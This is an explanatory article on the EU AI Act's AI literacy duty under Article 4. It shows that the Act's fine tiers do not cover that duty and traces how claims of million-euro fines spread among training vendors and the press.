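# The claim that breaching the EU AI Act's AI literacy duty brings direct fines

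## What the AI literacy duty requires and since when

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, obliges organisations that supply or use AI systems to see to their staff's AI literacy (roughly, their understanding of AI). The duty is binding, but the Act sets no fine for breaching it alone. Training and compliance firms, notably in Germany and France, have nonetheless warned that neglecting the duty is enough to risk a fine of millions of euros. Whether a breach can cost money in some other way, for instance under national law, is a separate question.

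### Who owes the duty

The AI Act is an EU regulation, number 2024/1689, so it applies directly in all member states. A directive generally binds companies only after national parliaments write it into their own law. Firms across the EU have therefore been bound by the AI literacy duty since the day it first applied, whether or not their own country had acted on AI by then.

Article 4 of the Act places the duty on providers and deployers, whatever their size or sector. Article 3 defines both terms, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definitions from the official consolidated text. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer is any person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal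 and non-professional.

The second definition covers many organisations that don't think of themselves as AI businesses. An office that uses a chatbot for its letters is a deployer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, states in its questions and answers, *AI Literacy*, that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertising copy or translate texts has to comply. The company should inform them of specific risks such as hallucination, the tendency of such systems to produce false statements that sound right.

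The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk (used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit) or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules.

The duty covers the AI literacy of an organisation's staff and of anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on its behalf. The Commission gives contractors, service providers and even clients as examples. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, a guide for freelancers, treats a self-employed person who works alone as fully covered. Such a person can be a deployer, since the definition includes individuals. But Article 4 refers to a deployer's staff and others acting for it, so it isn't obvious from the text what the duty requires of someone who has neither.

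Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers providers, deployers and "affected persons", such as a job applicant whom an AI system screens. Article 4 is narrower and obliges a company to educate only the people who run the system for it, not the applicant, although the company must consider the people the system will be used on.

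### The old wording and the new

The original Article 4, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI ..." in the people just described. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced that version on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people. A new sentence adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

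The rest of the original article remains. The duty still falls on all providers and deployers, who must still consider what their people already know, the context in which the systems will be used, and the people they will be used on. The verb is still "shall", which marks an obligation in EU legislation. The law firm A&O Shearman's newsletter *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) accordingly describes the revised duty as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. An obligation of means requires suitable effort but, unlike an obligation of result, does not require that the effort succeed.

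Clemens, following another commentator, describes the change as a move from a duty of result to a duty of means. That somewhat overstates it, because the words "to their best extent" already made the original a duty to try, and the Commission's questions and answers referred to its "best effort provisions". Under the old text, an authority could have asked whether a company's employees knew enough for the tools they were using, though the Act never settled how much was enough. The question under the new text is instead whether the company took measures that suit its people and its systems. A company that did nothing would breach either version.

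Two further paragraphs are new, and they place duties on public bodies without reducing the employer's duty. The Commission and the member states must help organisations comply, especially small and medium-sized ones, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate how they apply the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

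### How the wording came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no AI literacy duty. The European Parliament added one during the legislative negotiations, and it became Article 4 of the law the EU adopted in June 2024.

In November 2025, less than a year after the duty began to apply, the Commission proposed removing it from companies. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments, would instead have obliged the Commission and the member states to "encourage" providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy. The Commission cited feedback that a single rule did not suit every kind of organisation, and data showing an extra burden, particularly for smaller businesses.

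The European Commission was blunter in its slides for the member states that December. *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) described the existing duty as "vaguely formulated" and yet "subject to possible fines", and said the proposal would remove the binding obligation. Someone who believed the vendors' warnings could fairly cite that line, but it names no provision under which anyone would impose such a fine. In its questions and answers earlier that year, the Commission had attributed penalties for breaching Article 4 to national laws.

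The Commission estimated that the change to AI literacy would save businesses €222.75 million, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament's research service. That is over half of what the whole package of AI amendments could save, which is up to €429.5 million a year. Telecoms associations supported the change. The EU's data protection authorities opposed it in a joint opinion, the consumer organisation BEUC criticised it, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors asked legislators to keep the obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

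Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments legislate, then disagreed. The Council's negotiating position of 13 March 2026 kept the Commission's proposal to encourage AI literacy. The Council noted that other duties to train staff would remain, such as Article 26(2) for deployers of high-risk systems. Five days later, two parliamentary committees adopted a position that kept an obligation on providers and deployers, with official guidance to help them meet it. law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) called the treatment of AI literacy a central point of contention.

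A four-column draft of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from 8 May shows how the dispute ended, setting the three institutions' texts next to the compromise. Parliament kept a duty on companies, but a weaker one, to "take measures to support the development of" AI literacy. The recital that explains the change (recitals give a law's reasons and create no duties of their own) retains much of the Commission's reasoning about burdens on small firms but draws a milder conclusion. It rejects "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level" but still requires measures.

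Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

### What counts as enough

The Commission published its questions and answers on 7 May 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* records, so it wrote them for the stricter wording. Even then it asked for fairly little. As a minimum, an organisation should:

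- give its people a general understanding of AI, including which systems the organisation uses and what their opportunities and dangers are;
- consider whether it develops AI systems or only uses those of others;
- consider the risks of the particular systems, and what employees need to know about them;
- build its measures on that analysis, allowing for differences in what people already know and for the setting in which they work.

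Employers do not have to test what their employees know. They may train different groups to different depths, and they can normally treat someone with a degree or experience in AI development as literate, provided that this knowledge fits the tool. But the Commission said that in many cases, merely asking staff to read a system's instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient". It also said that nobody needs a certificate and that an organisation can keep an internal record of its training or other guidance. Article 4 does not require an AI officer, a governance board or any other particular structure.

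The German guidance is more recent and is based on the amended text. It comes from the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator that a German act of July 2026 made the country's main market surveillance authority for AI, responsible for supervising and enforcing the AI Act there. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* says Article 4 does not require standardised training, external certification, an AI officer, or regular advance checks by the authorities. Organisations may choose their own format, such as self-study, workshops or longer courses, and may run it in-house. The regulator also points them to free courses. It expects them to make plausible choices and to update the measures as the technology and its uses change.

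It also recommends recording what the measures were, how long they lasted and who took part. Article 4 does not require documentation, but an organisation can use these records to show that it complied. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a failure of due care, especially where harm results.

For the office with the chatbot, this is a modest exercise. Someone works out who uses the chatbot and for what, explains to those colleagues that its answers can contain made-up facts and what they must not type into it, and records the date and names. A hospital or bank with a high-risk system would have to do much more, because the people, risks and setting differ. Both the Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur let the organisation judge how much is needed. Their guidance is not law, and a court could read Article 4 more strictly, but an authority would find it awkward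 to demand a certificate that it has itself publicly described as unnecessary.

### When each part began to apply

The EU phased the AI Act in over several years, and the duty, the penalties and the supervision all started on different days.

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI literacy duty, in its original wording |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's chapter on penalties |
| 27 July 2026 | The present wording of the duty |
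| 2 August 2026 | Supervision and enforcement of the duty by national authorities |

The first date is undisputed, and the European Commission (2025) gives it in its general guide to the Act. The second comes from Article 113, which sets different start dates for different parts of the Act, and Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* lists it too. Sources give the last date as either 2 or 3 August 2026. The confusion goes back to the Commission's questions and answers of May 2025, which had the enforcement rules applying from 3 August in one answer and the national authorities starting work on 2 August in another. The better date is 2 August, because it is the Act's general date of application and appears in the version of the questions and answers that the Commission updated on 27 July 2026, as Clemens quotes it. The same amending regulation postponed the rules on high-risk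 systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but that delay does not affect Article 4.

The duty applied for six months before the penalty chapter did. An employer who ignored it in March 2025 was breaking EU law, but no authority could yet use that chapter to fine anyone, even for the practices that the Act prohibits outright. For the following year the chapter applied, but national supervision of Article 4 had not begun. That supervision began six days after the stricter wording went out of force. It is unclear whether authorities may still penalise failures from the earlier period. In its questions and answers, the Commission raises the possibility of penalties reaching back to February 2025, but answers only that cooperation between the authorities will ensure a coherent application of the rules.

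## Which breaches the AI Act fines, and why this one is not listed

The AI Act's own fines for companies are mainly in Article 99, which sets three maximum amounts and ties each to particular infringements. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current text, including the July 2026 changes.

### The three fine tiers

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
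|---|---|
| Engaging in a prohibited AI practice (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching a duty in Article 16, 22, 23, 24, 25(2) or (4), 26, 31, 33(1), (3) or (4), 34 or 50 | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or certifying bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |

The percentages refer to turnover in the previous financial year. For large companies, the maximum fine is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which make up most companies in the EU, Article 99(6) sets the maximum at whichever is lower. A new Article 99(6a) also applies the lower maximum to small mid-caps, which have outgrown the SME definition but are not yet large, except when the fine is for a prohibited practice. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million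 could therefore be fined up to €35 million for a prohibited practice, but no more than €3 million for breaching one of the listed duties.

Article 4, which sets out the AI literacy duty, is in none of the three tiers of fines. Almost everything in the €15 million tier concerns high-risk systems. Articles 16 and 22 to 24 bind the companies that make, represent, import or distribute such systems, Article 25 requires suppliers to cooperate with one another, and Article 26 binds deployers. Articles 31, 33 and 34 cover the bodies that certify systems. Only Article 50, which requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI such as chatbots and deepfakes, regularly applies to systems that are not high-risk. The AI literacy duty applies to practically every organisation that uses AI at work, so it would have been by far the broadest entry on the list.

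Besides the AI literacy duty, Article 99(4) also leaves out a duty that takes much more work than briefing staff about a chatbot. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the systems.

### Oversight or choice

The Act gives no reason for the omission, which could plausibly have been an accident in the original negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no AI literacy duty, but it had a catch-all fine. A working draft from the European Parliament (2022) reproduces that fine, which was up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for non-compliance with "any requirements or obligations under this Regulation" outside Articles 5 and 10. Those two articles had a separate tier. The draft cuts the catch-all fine to €10 million or 2%.

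The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included both a literacy duty, in Amendment 214, and a catch-all fine. The law firm bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence* describes that fine as up to €10 million for breaching any requirement or obligation outside Articles 5, 10 and 13.

If that text had become law, the catch-all would probably have covered the literacy duty, so the warnings about fines would have had a reasonable basis. There would still have been some doubt, because the catch-all covered non-compliance "of the AI system or foundation model", and an employer can neglect its staff's AI literacy while the system itself meets every requirement. But obligations fall on companies rather than systems, so the word "obligations" would have meant little unless the catch-all also covered what companies did.

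The final Act instead lists named articles. A note from the Council presidency, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), shows how the literacy duty could have been left off the list. By 25 September 2023, negotiators had prepared Articles 70 to 85 for confirmation, including the article on fines, then number 71, but they had not prepared Parliament's literacy article. If they settled the fines first and the literacy duty later, they may never have gone back to the list. This is a guess based on the order of work, and nothing in the note confirms it.

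The 2026 amendment makes it much less likely that Article 4 was left off the list of fines by oversight. The European Parliament and Council of the EU rewrote Article 4 and amended Article 99 in the same regulation. They added Article 25(2) and (4) to the €15 million tier and created the rule for small mid-caps, but did not add Article 4. They were aware of the subject of fines, since the Commission had raised it in its slides of December 2025. They also had little reason to attach a €15 million fine to a duty they were softening, and a Council draft from the 2026 negotiations even called a general obligation on companies "ineffective".

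The recital on the new Article 4 calls AI literacy a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", without specifying which sanctions. The penalties that member states must lay down under Article 99(1) are enough to explain the phrase, so it doesn't have to mean a direct fine under the Act.

The amendment also changed Article 99(1). The original, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, required member states to set penalties for "infringements" of the Act and mentioned warnings and non-monetary measures as options. The new version says "any infringement" and adds administrative fines to the options. This makes it clearer that national penalties should cover duties outside the list, including Article 4, but it leaves the amounts to national law and does not extend the three EU tiers to those duties.

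### Whether a court could read the duty into the list

Article 99(4) applies to non-compliance with "any of the following provisions" and then lists them, without a "such as" or "in particular" that would let an authority treat them as examples. The EU's Court of Justice has long required a clear and unambiguous legal basis for a penalty, even one that is not criminal. A court could fine a breach of Article 4 under Article 99(4) only by adding an entry that the legislators left out twice.

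The legislators could also have used broader wording, as they did in the two neighbouring articles. Article 100(3) lets the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, fine EU institutions up to €750,000 for breaching any requirement or obligation other than those in Article 5. Article 101(1)(a) lets the Commission fine makers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different products run, for infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act.

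It is debatable how much this contrast proves. Article 100(3) repeats the wording of the 2021 catch-all almost exactly, including the awkward "of the AI system", so it may be a leftover rather than a considered choice. Oddly, an EU institution that neglects its staff's AI literacy is arguably open to a fine under EU law, while a private company that does the same with the same chatbot is not. Article 101 matters less here because Article 4 binds providers and deployers of AI systems, so a company that only makes models has no literacy duty.

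### The exception for companies under the AI Office

Article 75c of the Act is better evidence that the list is closed, because it lifts the list's limits for a small group of companies. *Article 75c*, a page on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, which annotates the law, marks the whole article as new in 2026. The article lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI systems directly, fine these companies for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". With that wording, the legislators acknowledged that some duties are missing from the list.

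As worded, this power covers Article 4, so a company in this group can be fined directly under EU law for neglecting AI literacy, with the same cap of €15 million or 3% of turnover as for the listed duties. Such fines have been possible since 2 August 2026. If the company then ignores an order to correct the breach, the AI Office can add periodic penalty payments.

Under Article 75(1), the AI Office supervises a narrow group of AI systems. These are systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same undertaking, and systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. There are exceptions for areas such as product safety, law enforcement, financial supervision and the courts. The AI Office's power covers the providers of these systems, and deployers only if they are also the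 provider or belong to the same undertaking. An accountancy firm whose employees use a chatbot from one of the big AI companies is a deployer with no such tie to the provider, so it remains under national supervision.

The power depends on the system as well as the company. If a big AI company's payroll staff use another firm's software without being trained, that lapse doesn't involve a system the AI Office supervises.

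### How missing training can still lead to a fine

Everyone else can receive an EU fine only for some other infringement. The closest is a breach of Article 26(2), which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that assigned an untrained clerk to oversee its credit-scoring system would breach that duty, and breaches of Article 26 are in the €15 million tier.

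Article 26(2) doesn't apply yet, because it is among the postponed high-risk rules. It starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Even then, Article 111(2) generally exempts systems already on the market before those dates until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 26(2) concerns the people who oversee the system, so a general lack of AI training in the same bank would not be a finable breach under it.

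Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that businesses providing or deploying certain systems have had to meet the transparency rules in Article 50 since 2 August 2026. A marketing employee who has never heard of those rules might publish a realistic AI-generated video of a real person without disclosing how it was made. The employer could then be fined for breaching Article 50. Prohibited practices can bring a higher fine. For example, a manager who doesn't know that the Act generally bans inferring employees' emotions at work might turn on that feature in a video-call tool. Better training might have prevented either breach, but the fine would be for the missing disclosure or the emotion tracking.

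A company can be fined for misleading an authority about its AI literacy training. Suppose a market surveillance authority asks a company how it trains its staff, and the company sends back an attendance list for a course that never took place. It has supplied misleading information and could be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company that truthfully answers that it has done nothing admits to breaching Article 4 but would not face this fine.

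Training can also affect the amount. Article 99(7) tells authorities what to weigh when they decide whether to fine and how much. Among the factors are:

- how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and how much harm it did;
- the company's degree of responsibility, given the technical and organisational measures it had taken;
- whether it acted intentionally or negligently;
- how far it cooperated with the authority, and what it did to limit the harm;
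- any other aggravating or mitigating factor, such as money gained or losses avoided.

None of these factors mentions AI literacy, but staff training is an organisational measure. An employer that gave its staff no guidance at all will find it harder to argue that their mistake was unforeseeable. One with a dated record of a sensible briefing can offer it in mitigation. These factors apply only once there is a finable infringement, and they can raise or lower the fine only within the existing ceiling.

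### Two companies compared

Two hypothetical companies let their office staff use a bought-in chatbot without guidance. One is a manufacturer with 200 employees and a turnover of €40 million, and the other is an industrial group with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. Neither builds AI models.

The manufacturer is an SME, which the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* defines as a company with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. In each tier, an SME's maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. For a prohibited practice, the manufacturer could therefore be fined at most €2.8 million, which is 7% of its €40 million turnover and less than the fixed €35 million. For the group, the higher figure applies, so its maximum is 7% of €2 billion, or €140 million.

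| Infringement | Manufacturer (€40 million) | Group (€2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €2.8 million | €140 million |
| Breach of a duty listed in Article 99(4) | €1.2 million | €60 million |
| Misleading information to an authority | €400,000 | €20 million |
| Untrained office staff and no other infringement | No EU fine tier applies | No EU fine tier applies |

The manufacturer could never owe the €35 million or €15 million named in the Act's fine tiers, whatever it did. No tier covers untrained staff alone, so neither company has a maximum fine to calculate for that. If the group had built the chatbot itself, on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office could supervise it as both provider and deployer, and the maximum for the same untrained staff would be €60 million.

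## How the warning of million-euro fines spread

A manager at either company could still have read that untrained staff put millions of euros at risk. Some vendors and journalists named €35 million, others €15 million, and others no figure. These figures come from real provisions of the AI Act or from old drafts of it. Nobody appears to have counted the warnings, so it is unclear how common they were.

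### €35 million or 7%

In the most drastic version of the claim, breaching the AI literacy duty brings the Act's highest fine, which is for prohibited practices. For example, *Non-Compliance With EU AI Act Could Cost Firms €35 Million*, published by the German financial news service boerse-global.de on 5 June 2026, reported that Article 4 would make AI training mandatory from 2 August 2026, although the duty had already applied for sixteen months, and that violations "can draw fines of up to €35 million".

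Two days later, the same service's *As EU AI Act Nears, German Courts Send a Warning* (2026) put the Act's maximum fine at 13% of worldwide turnover. The Act's highest tier is 7%. The article also mentions that fines under several laws can add up, so the 13% probably combines that 7% with the maximums of 4% under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and 2% under NIS-2 (its cybersecurity directive). A company would risk that much only by committing the most heavily fined kind of breach under all three laws. The article covers AI governance in general, not only literacy.

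Jackson (2025) gave an earlier example in *EU AI Act*, an article published on the technology news site TechRepublic the day the duty began. Jackson introduced the prohibitions and the literacy duty together and wrote that businesses ignoring "these requirements" risked a fine of up to 7% of turnover. Only breaches of the prohibitions carried that fine, and even for those the penalty chapter did not apply until six months later. Jackson also quoted Kirsten Rulf, a partner at the consultancy BCG, who said the prohibitions concerned "very few" companies, so readers who believed her could connect the 7% only with AI literacy.

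### €15 million or 3%

A literacy fine is more believable in the middle tier, which covers compliance duties rather than banned practices. AI Engineering Wiki, an undated reference site, has a table of penalties that lists "Non-compliance with Art. 4 (AI literacy)" as the only entry in the row for €15 million or 3%. The rows above and below it are correct, so whoever made the table evidently knew the three tiers but put Article 4 where the list of other articles belongs. The numbering may have contributed to the mistake, since the €15 million fine is in Article 99(4), but that is a guess.

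The figure also reached the Spanish press. On 23 July 2026, the day before the EU published the new wording of the duty, Muñoz-Gallego (2026) reported the change in *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, under a headline suggesting that the €15 million fine for not training staff was now in doubt. The EU had softened the duty, but there was no such fine.

The clearest French example is *Formations IA* (2026), a Journal du Net column of 1 September in which Myriam Maguer, of the consultancy BeChange Conseil, attacks the use of fear to sell AI courses. She correctly explains that €35 million or 7% is the ceiling for prohibited practices, not for a lack of training. But she also writes that since 2 August, national authorities can punish missing literacy measures with fines of up to €15 million or 3%. Her date for the start of supervision is right, but those fines apply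 to the duties listed in Article 99(4), which do not include AI literacy. Other French texts that name a fine for AI literacy are hard to find, though more may well exist.

### Figures left over from drafts

*AI training obligation*, a guide by the German training company Haufe Akademie, gives a maximum fine of €30 million or 6% of turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules. The Act contains no such fine. *KI-VO* (2023), the law firm Taylor Wessing's chart of the penalties then under negotiation, shows that the figure comes from drafts of the Act. Even in the Commission's draft, that amount was mainly for prohibited practices, and most high-risk duties carried a lower fine. The guide advertises an event in June 2026, so Haufe Akademie was still using the figure two years after the EU adopted a different one.

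The figure of €7.5 million or 1.5% is also outdated. The political agreement of December 2023 set it as the lowest tier of fines, for supplying incorrect information to authorities. The final Act kept the amount but lowered the percentage to 1%, which Taylor Wessing's later chart, *Bußgelder der KI-VO* (2024), already showed in March 2024. It is hard to find a warning that links this tier to AI literacy with either percentage. Anyone who made that link would be confusing a failure to train staff with supplying incorrect information to an authority.

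### Warnings without a figure for literacy

Some sellers don't state a fine for breaching Article 4, so their wording is harder to fault. iio.space's *EU AI Act*, an undated page for a 40-minute online course, states that the literacy duty already applies. Two sentences later, it warns that "lack of knowledge is no protection" and then mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Act does allow such fines, but a reader who has just learned of a duty to have knowledge, and is then warned about lacking it, will naturally assume the fines are for breaching that duty.

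Projekt 29, a German compliance consultancy, advertised a "KI-Führerschein" (AI driving licence) shortly before the duty began. In the advertisement, Bernhard Brunner, a compliance expert at a partner firm, says that the Act creates a clear training obligation and that whoever fails to act risks fines and reputational damage. His statement isn't strictly false, because member states must set their own penalties for breaches outside the EU list. But he names no amount or legal basis, so a customer could not have told from it whether the fine was €500 or €35 million, or whether any authority could yet impose one.

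Haufe Akademie's summary has a milder form of the same problem. One bullet point warns that a company ignoring the training requirement may be liable for damage, then adds that high-risk violations will "also" bring fines of up to €30 million. Someone skimming the page could easily miss that the two sentences concern different duties and that the second applies only to companies with high-risk systems.

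### Why the claim was easy to believe

Confusion was likely because the prohibitions and the literacy duty both began to apply on 2 February 2025, and law firms and journalists announced them together. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's notice published two days before that date, has both in its headline. Announcing them together was not a mistake, but the Act's highest fine applies only to the prohibitions. A writer who shortened such a notice to "new rules, fines of up to €35 million" would have implied that the fine also applied to the literacy duty, without inventing anything.

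Lawyers' summaries of the fines also left room for the claim. Latham & Watkins' *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025) first gives the fine for prohibited practices, then states that "other violations" bring fines of up to €15 million or €7.5 million depending on their severity. The tier actually depends on which provision is breached. Someone who reads that summary and knows that Article 4 is binding will conclude that breaching it is one of the other violations. Greenberg Traurig's *EU AI Act* (2025) is even less specific, listing fines of up to €35 million or 7% for "AI Act violations" in general.

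Taylor Wessing's 2024 chart is more careful because it lists the articles in the middle tier of fines. But the heading above them reads "Alle Pflichten außerhalb von Art. 5, namentlich", or "all duties outside Article 5", followed by either "namely" or "in particular". "Namely" would match the Act, where the list is complete, but "in particular" would make the articles only examples, and Article 4 could be another. A trainer who copied the heading without the list would have seemed to have a law firm's backing for warning of a €15 million literacy fine.

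No one can prove that any particular vendor took its figure from one of these summaries, but the summaries show that a reader could arrive at the claim in good faith. The Commission's mention of "possible fines" in its December 2025 slides could only have reinforced the impression.

### The market for courses

Sellers of training clearly stood to gain from the duty. Hub France IA, a French AI association, was already offering a one-morning course in November 2024. It promised in its leaflet, *Comprendre les implications du règlement européen sur l’IA* (2024), that attending would allow a company to meet the legal requirement. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, complained in an undated comment, *AI training requirements should be reformed to be more practical*, that Article 4 had led to abstract, one-off courses with little practical value.

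Global Knowledge's French guide *AI Act 2026* (August 2026) lists the three tiers of fines without adding AI literacy to any of them. But the training company also writes that the literacy duty "directly reinforces the urgency of the Training/HR segment". "Segment" is a marketing term for a group of customers, and the phrase reads like part of a sales plan.

Maguer goes further and argues that a whole market benefits from the confusion. In Journal du Net she reports that three weeks after the EU had postponed the high-risk rules, HR directors were still getting invitations to courses that would make them compliant "before the fine". She also describes an HR director who left one of these sessions with a ten-point checklist. He knew he was risking something, but he didn't know what, or how to judge the CV-sorting tool his department had used for two years. This is the account of one consultant,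 who competes for the same customers.

Having something to gain from alarm does not prove that anyone meant to mislead. Jackson and Muñoz-Gallego were reporting the news rather than advertising a course, and Maguer repeated the €15 million figure while arguing against scare tactics. Nothing in the sellers' texts shows that they knew their warnings were wrong. Careless copying explains most of the examples at least as well as deliberate deception does, particularly Haufe Akademie's figure, which came from an outdated draft.

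Other sellers advertised AI training without threatening fines. *AI Literacy kompakt*, a May 2025 brochure from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, used the heading "obligation to provide AI training since February 2025" and offered a four-hour course for up to 20 people at €2,000 plus travel. It did not mention penalties. In the 2025 podcast *KI-Schulung für Unternehmen* from Telekom MMS, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, a project manager at the company presented a 90-minute online course. Her customers included bakeries, road builders and leisure parks, and participants mostly wanted to know whether the course had prepared them well enough. She did not threaten fines either, but she overstated the duty by claiming that companies must prove their staff's competence, and she offered certificates of attendance as proof.

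### The corrections

Accurate statements were available from the beginning. Before the duty applied, the law firm CMS explained in *Compulsory or optional?* that Article 4 imposes no penalties for breaches. On 5 February 2025, three days after the duty began, Ohnemus (2025), in *What the EU AI Act Requires Since 2025 and How to Prepare*, told customers of the German digital agency diva-e that there were no immediate sanctions. *Employer AI Literacy Obligations Under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, states more precisely that the Act itself has no specific penalty for this duty and leaves penalties to the member states.

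Haufe Akademie corrects the claim on a page that also sells courses, although the correction gives readers less reason to buy one in a hurry. When it addresses what happens if a company ignores the training requirement, it writes that "Article 4 does not directly impose fines" and instead describes the risk of liability for damage that proper training could have prevented. It gives an outdated maximum fine of €30 million, but this does not affect its answer, which is right about the EU's fine tiers.

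The opposite mistake is to treat a duty without a fine as only an appeal. Clear examples are hard to find, but Ohnemus comes close. She first describes a mandate, then says that without immediate sanctions it is "advisable" for companies that want to use AI in the long term to start early. This makes an obligation already in force sound like advice. *Take-Aways (AI)*, a summary of the Commission's questions and answers on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, contradicts this reading, stating that Article 4 is a legal duty, not just a recommendation.

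### Before and after August 2026

In the months before 2 August 2026, that date was presented as a deadline. boerse-global.de wrote that German businesses were "hurtling toward" it, as if the duty itself would begin that day. Once the date had passed, vendors could no longer use it as a deadline, but they could point out that national supervision had started. MuchSkills, a skills-software company, did so on 4 August in *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), although the subheading was "The real risk isn't being fined". The company saw a greater danger in the questionable decisions that people make with AI they don't understand.

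The warnings continued nonetheless. Maguer's €15 million figure appeared four weeks after supervision began on 2 August, and she presents the fine as what changed on that date. On 25 September, Elaheh Momeni, co-CEO of the AI company eMentalist, published *Der EU AI Act ist eine Pflichtlektüre für alle*, a guest comment in the Austrian trade paper medianet (Momeni, 2026). She listed demonstrable AI literacy, documentation and the labelling of AI-generated content, and warned that carelessness here risked "severe penalties". Her warning is sound for labelling, since companies can be fined for breaching Article 50, but the three EU tiers of fines do not cover the literacy duty. She also still described a duty to ensure sufficient knowledge, two months after the EU had dropped that wording.

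Other writers were also slow to update their descriptions of the duty. On 8 October, Fernandez (2026) still wrote in *Formation IA en entreprise*, a guide for a Paris web agency, that Article 4 required a sufficient level of AI literacy. But he also gave a better argument for training than the threat of a fine. He cited an OECD survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized companies in seven countries, 31% of which used generative AI in 2024. Between 11.3% and 29.4% of those users, depending on the country, reported that staff had taken part in AI-related training.

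By 2 November, *KI-Kompetenz nach dem Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article on Mittelstand Cafe, a German news site for small and medium-sized businesses, reflected the new text. Its summary describes the duty as "Förderpflicht statt Kompetenzgarantie", an obligation to support AI literacy rather than guarantee it.

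## What national authorities and courts can do about a breach

For most companies, a fine for neglecting AI literacy alone could come only from national law. Article 99(1) of the AI Act requires member states to set penalties and other enforcement measures for "any infringement" of the Act by operators, a term that includes providers and deployers. The penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

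### Whether states must fine a breach

The words "any infringement" mean that a member state needs some response to a breach of Article 4, but it may choose a warning or an order instead of a fine. A state that chooses a fine may set the maximum, as long as the amount is proportionate. A large national fine for neglecting AI literacy is therefore possible in principle, but a national parliament would have to create it first.

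Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties but does not itself allow anyone to fine a company. If a state has no penalty for a breach of Article 4, the Commission can take that state to the EU's Court of Justice, but an employer there still owes no fine. The Court dealt with a similar gap in 2004, in a case about counterfeit goods in transit through Austria (C-60/02). An EU regulation required member states to set penalties, and it was unclear whether Austrian law punished mere transit. The Court held that if Austrian law did not, Austrian judges could not impose a criminal penalty, even if the gap breached EU law.

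### Germany's own list of fines

Germany set its penalties in the KI-MIG, a July 2026 act that also names the country's AI authorities. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the official text, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 28 July. The act took effect the next day, almost a year after the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025.

Section 15 of the KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that the EU's three tiers leave out. It covers four articles of the AI Act:

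- Article 21, under which providers of high-risk systems must give authorities documents and access;
- Article 27, under which some deployers must assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights;
- Article 45, under which certifying bodies must keep the authorities and one another informed;
- Article 86, under which people affected by certain high-risk systems can demand an explanation of a decision.

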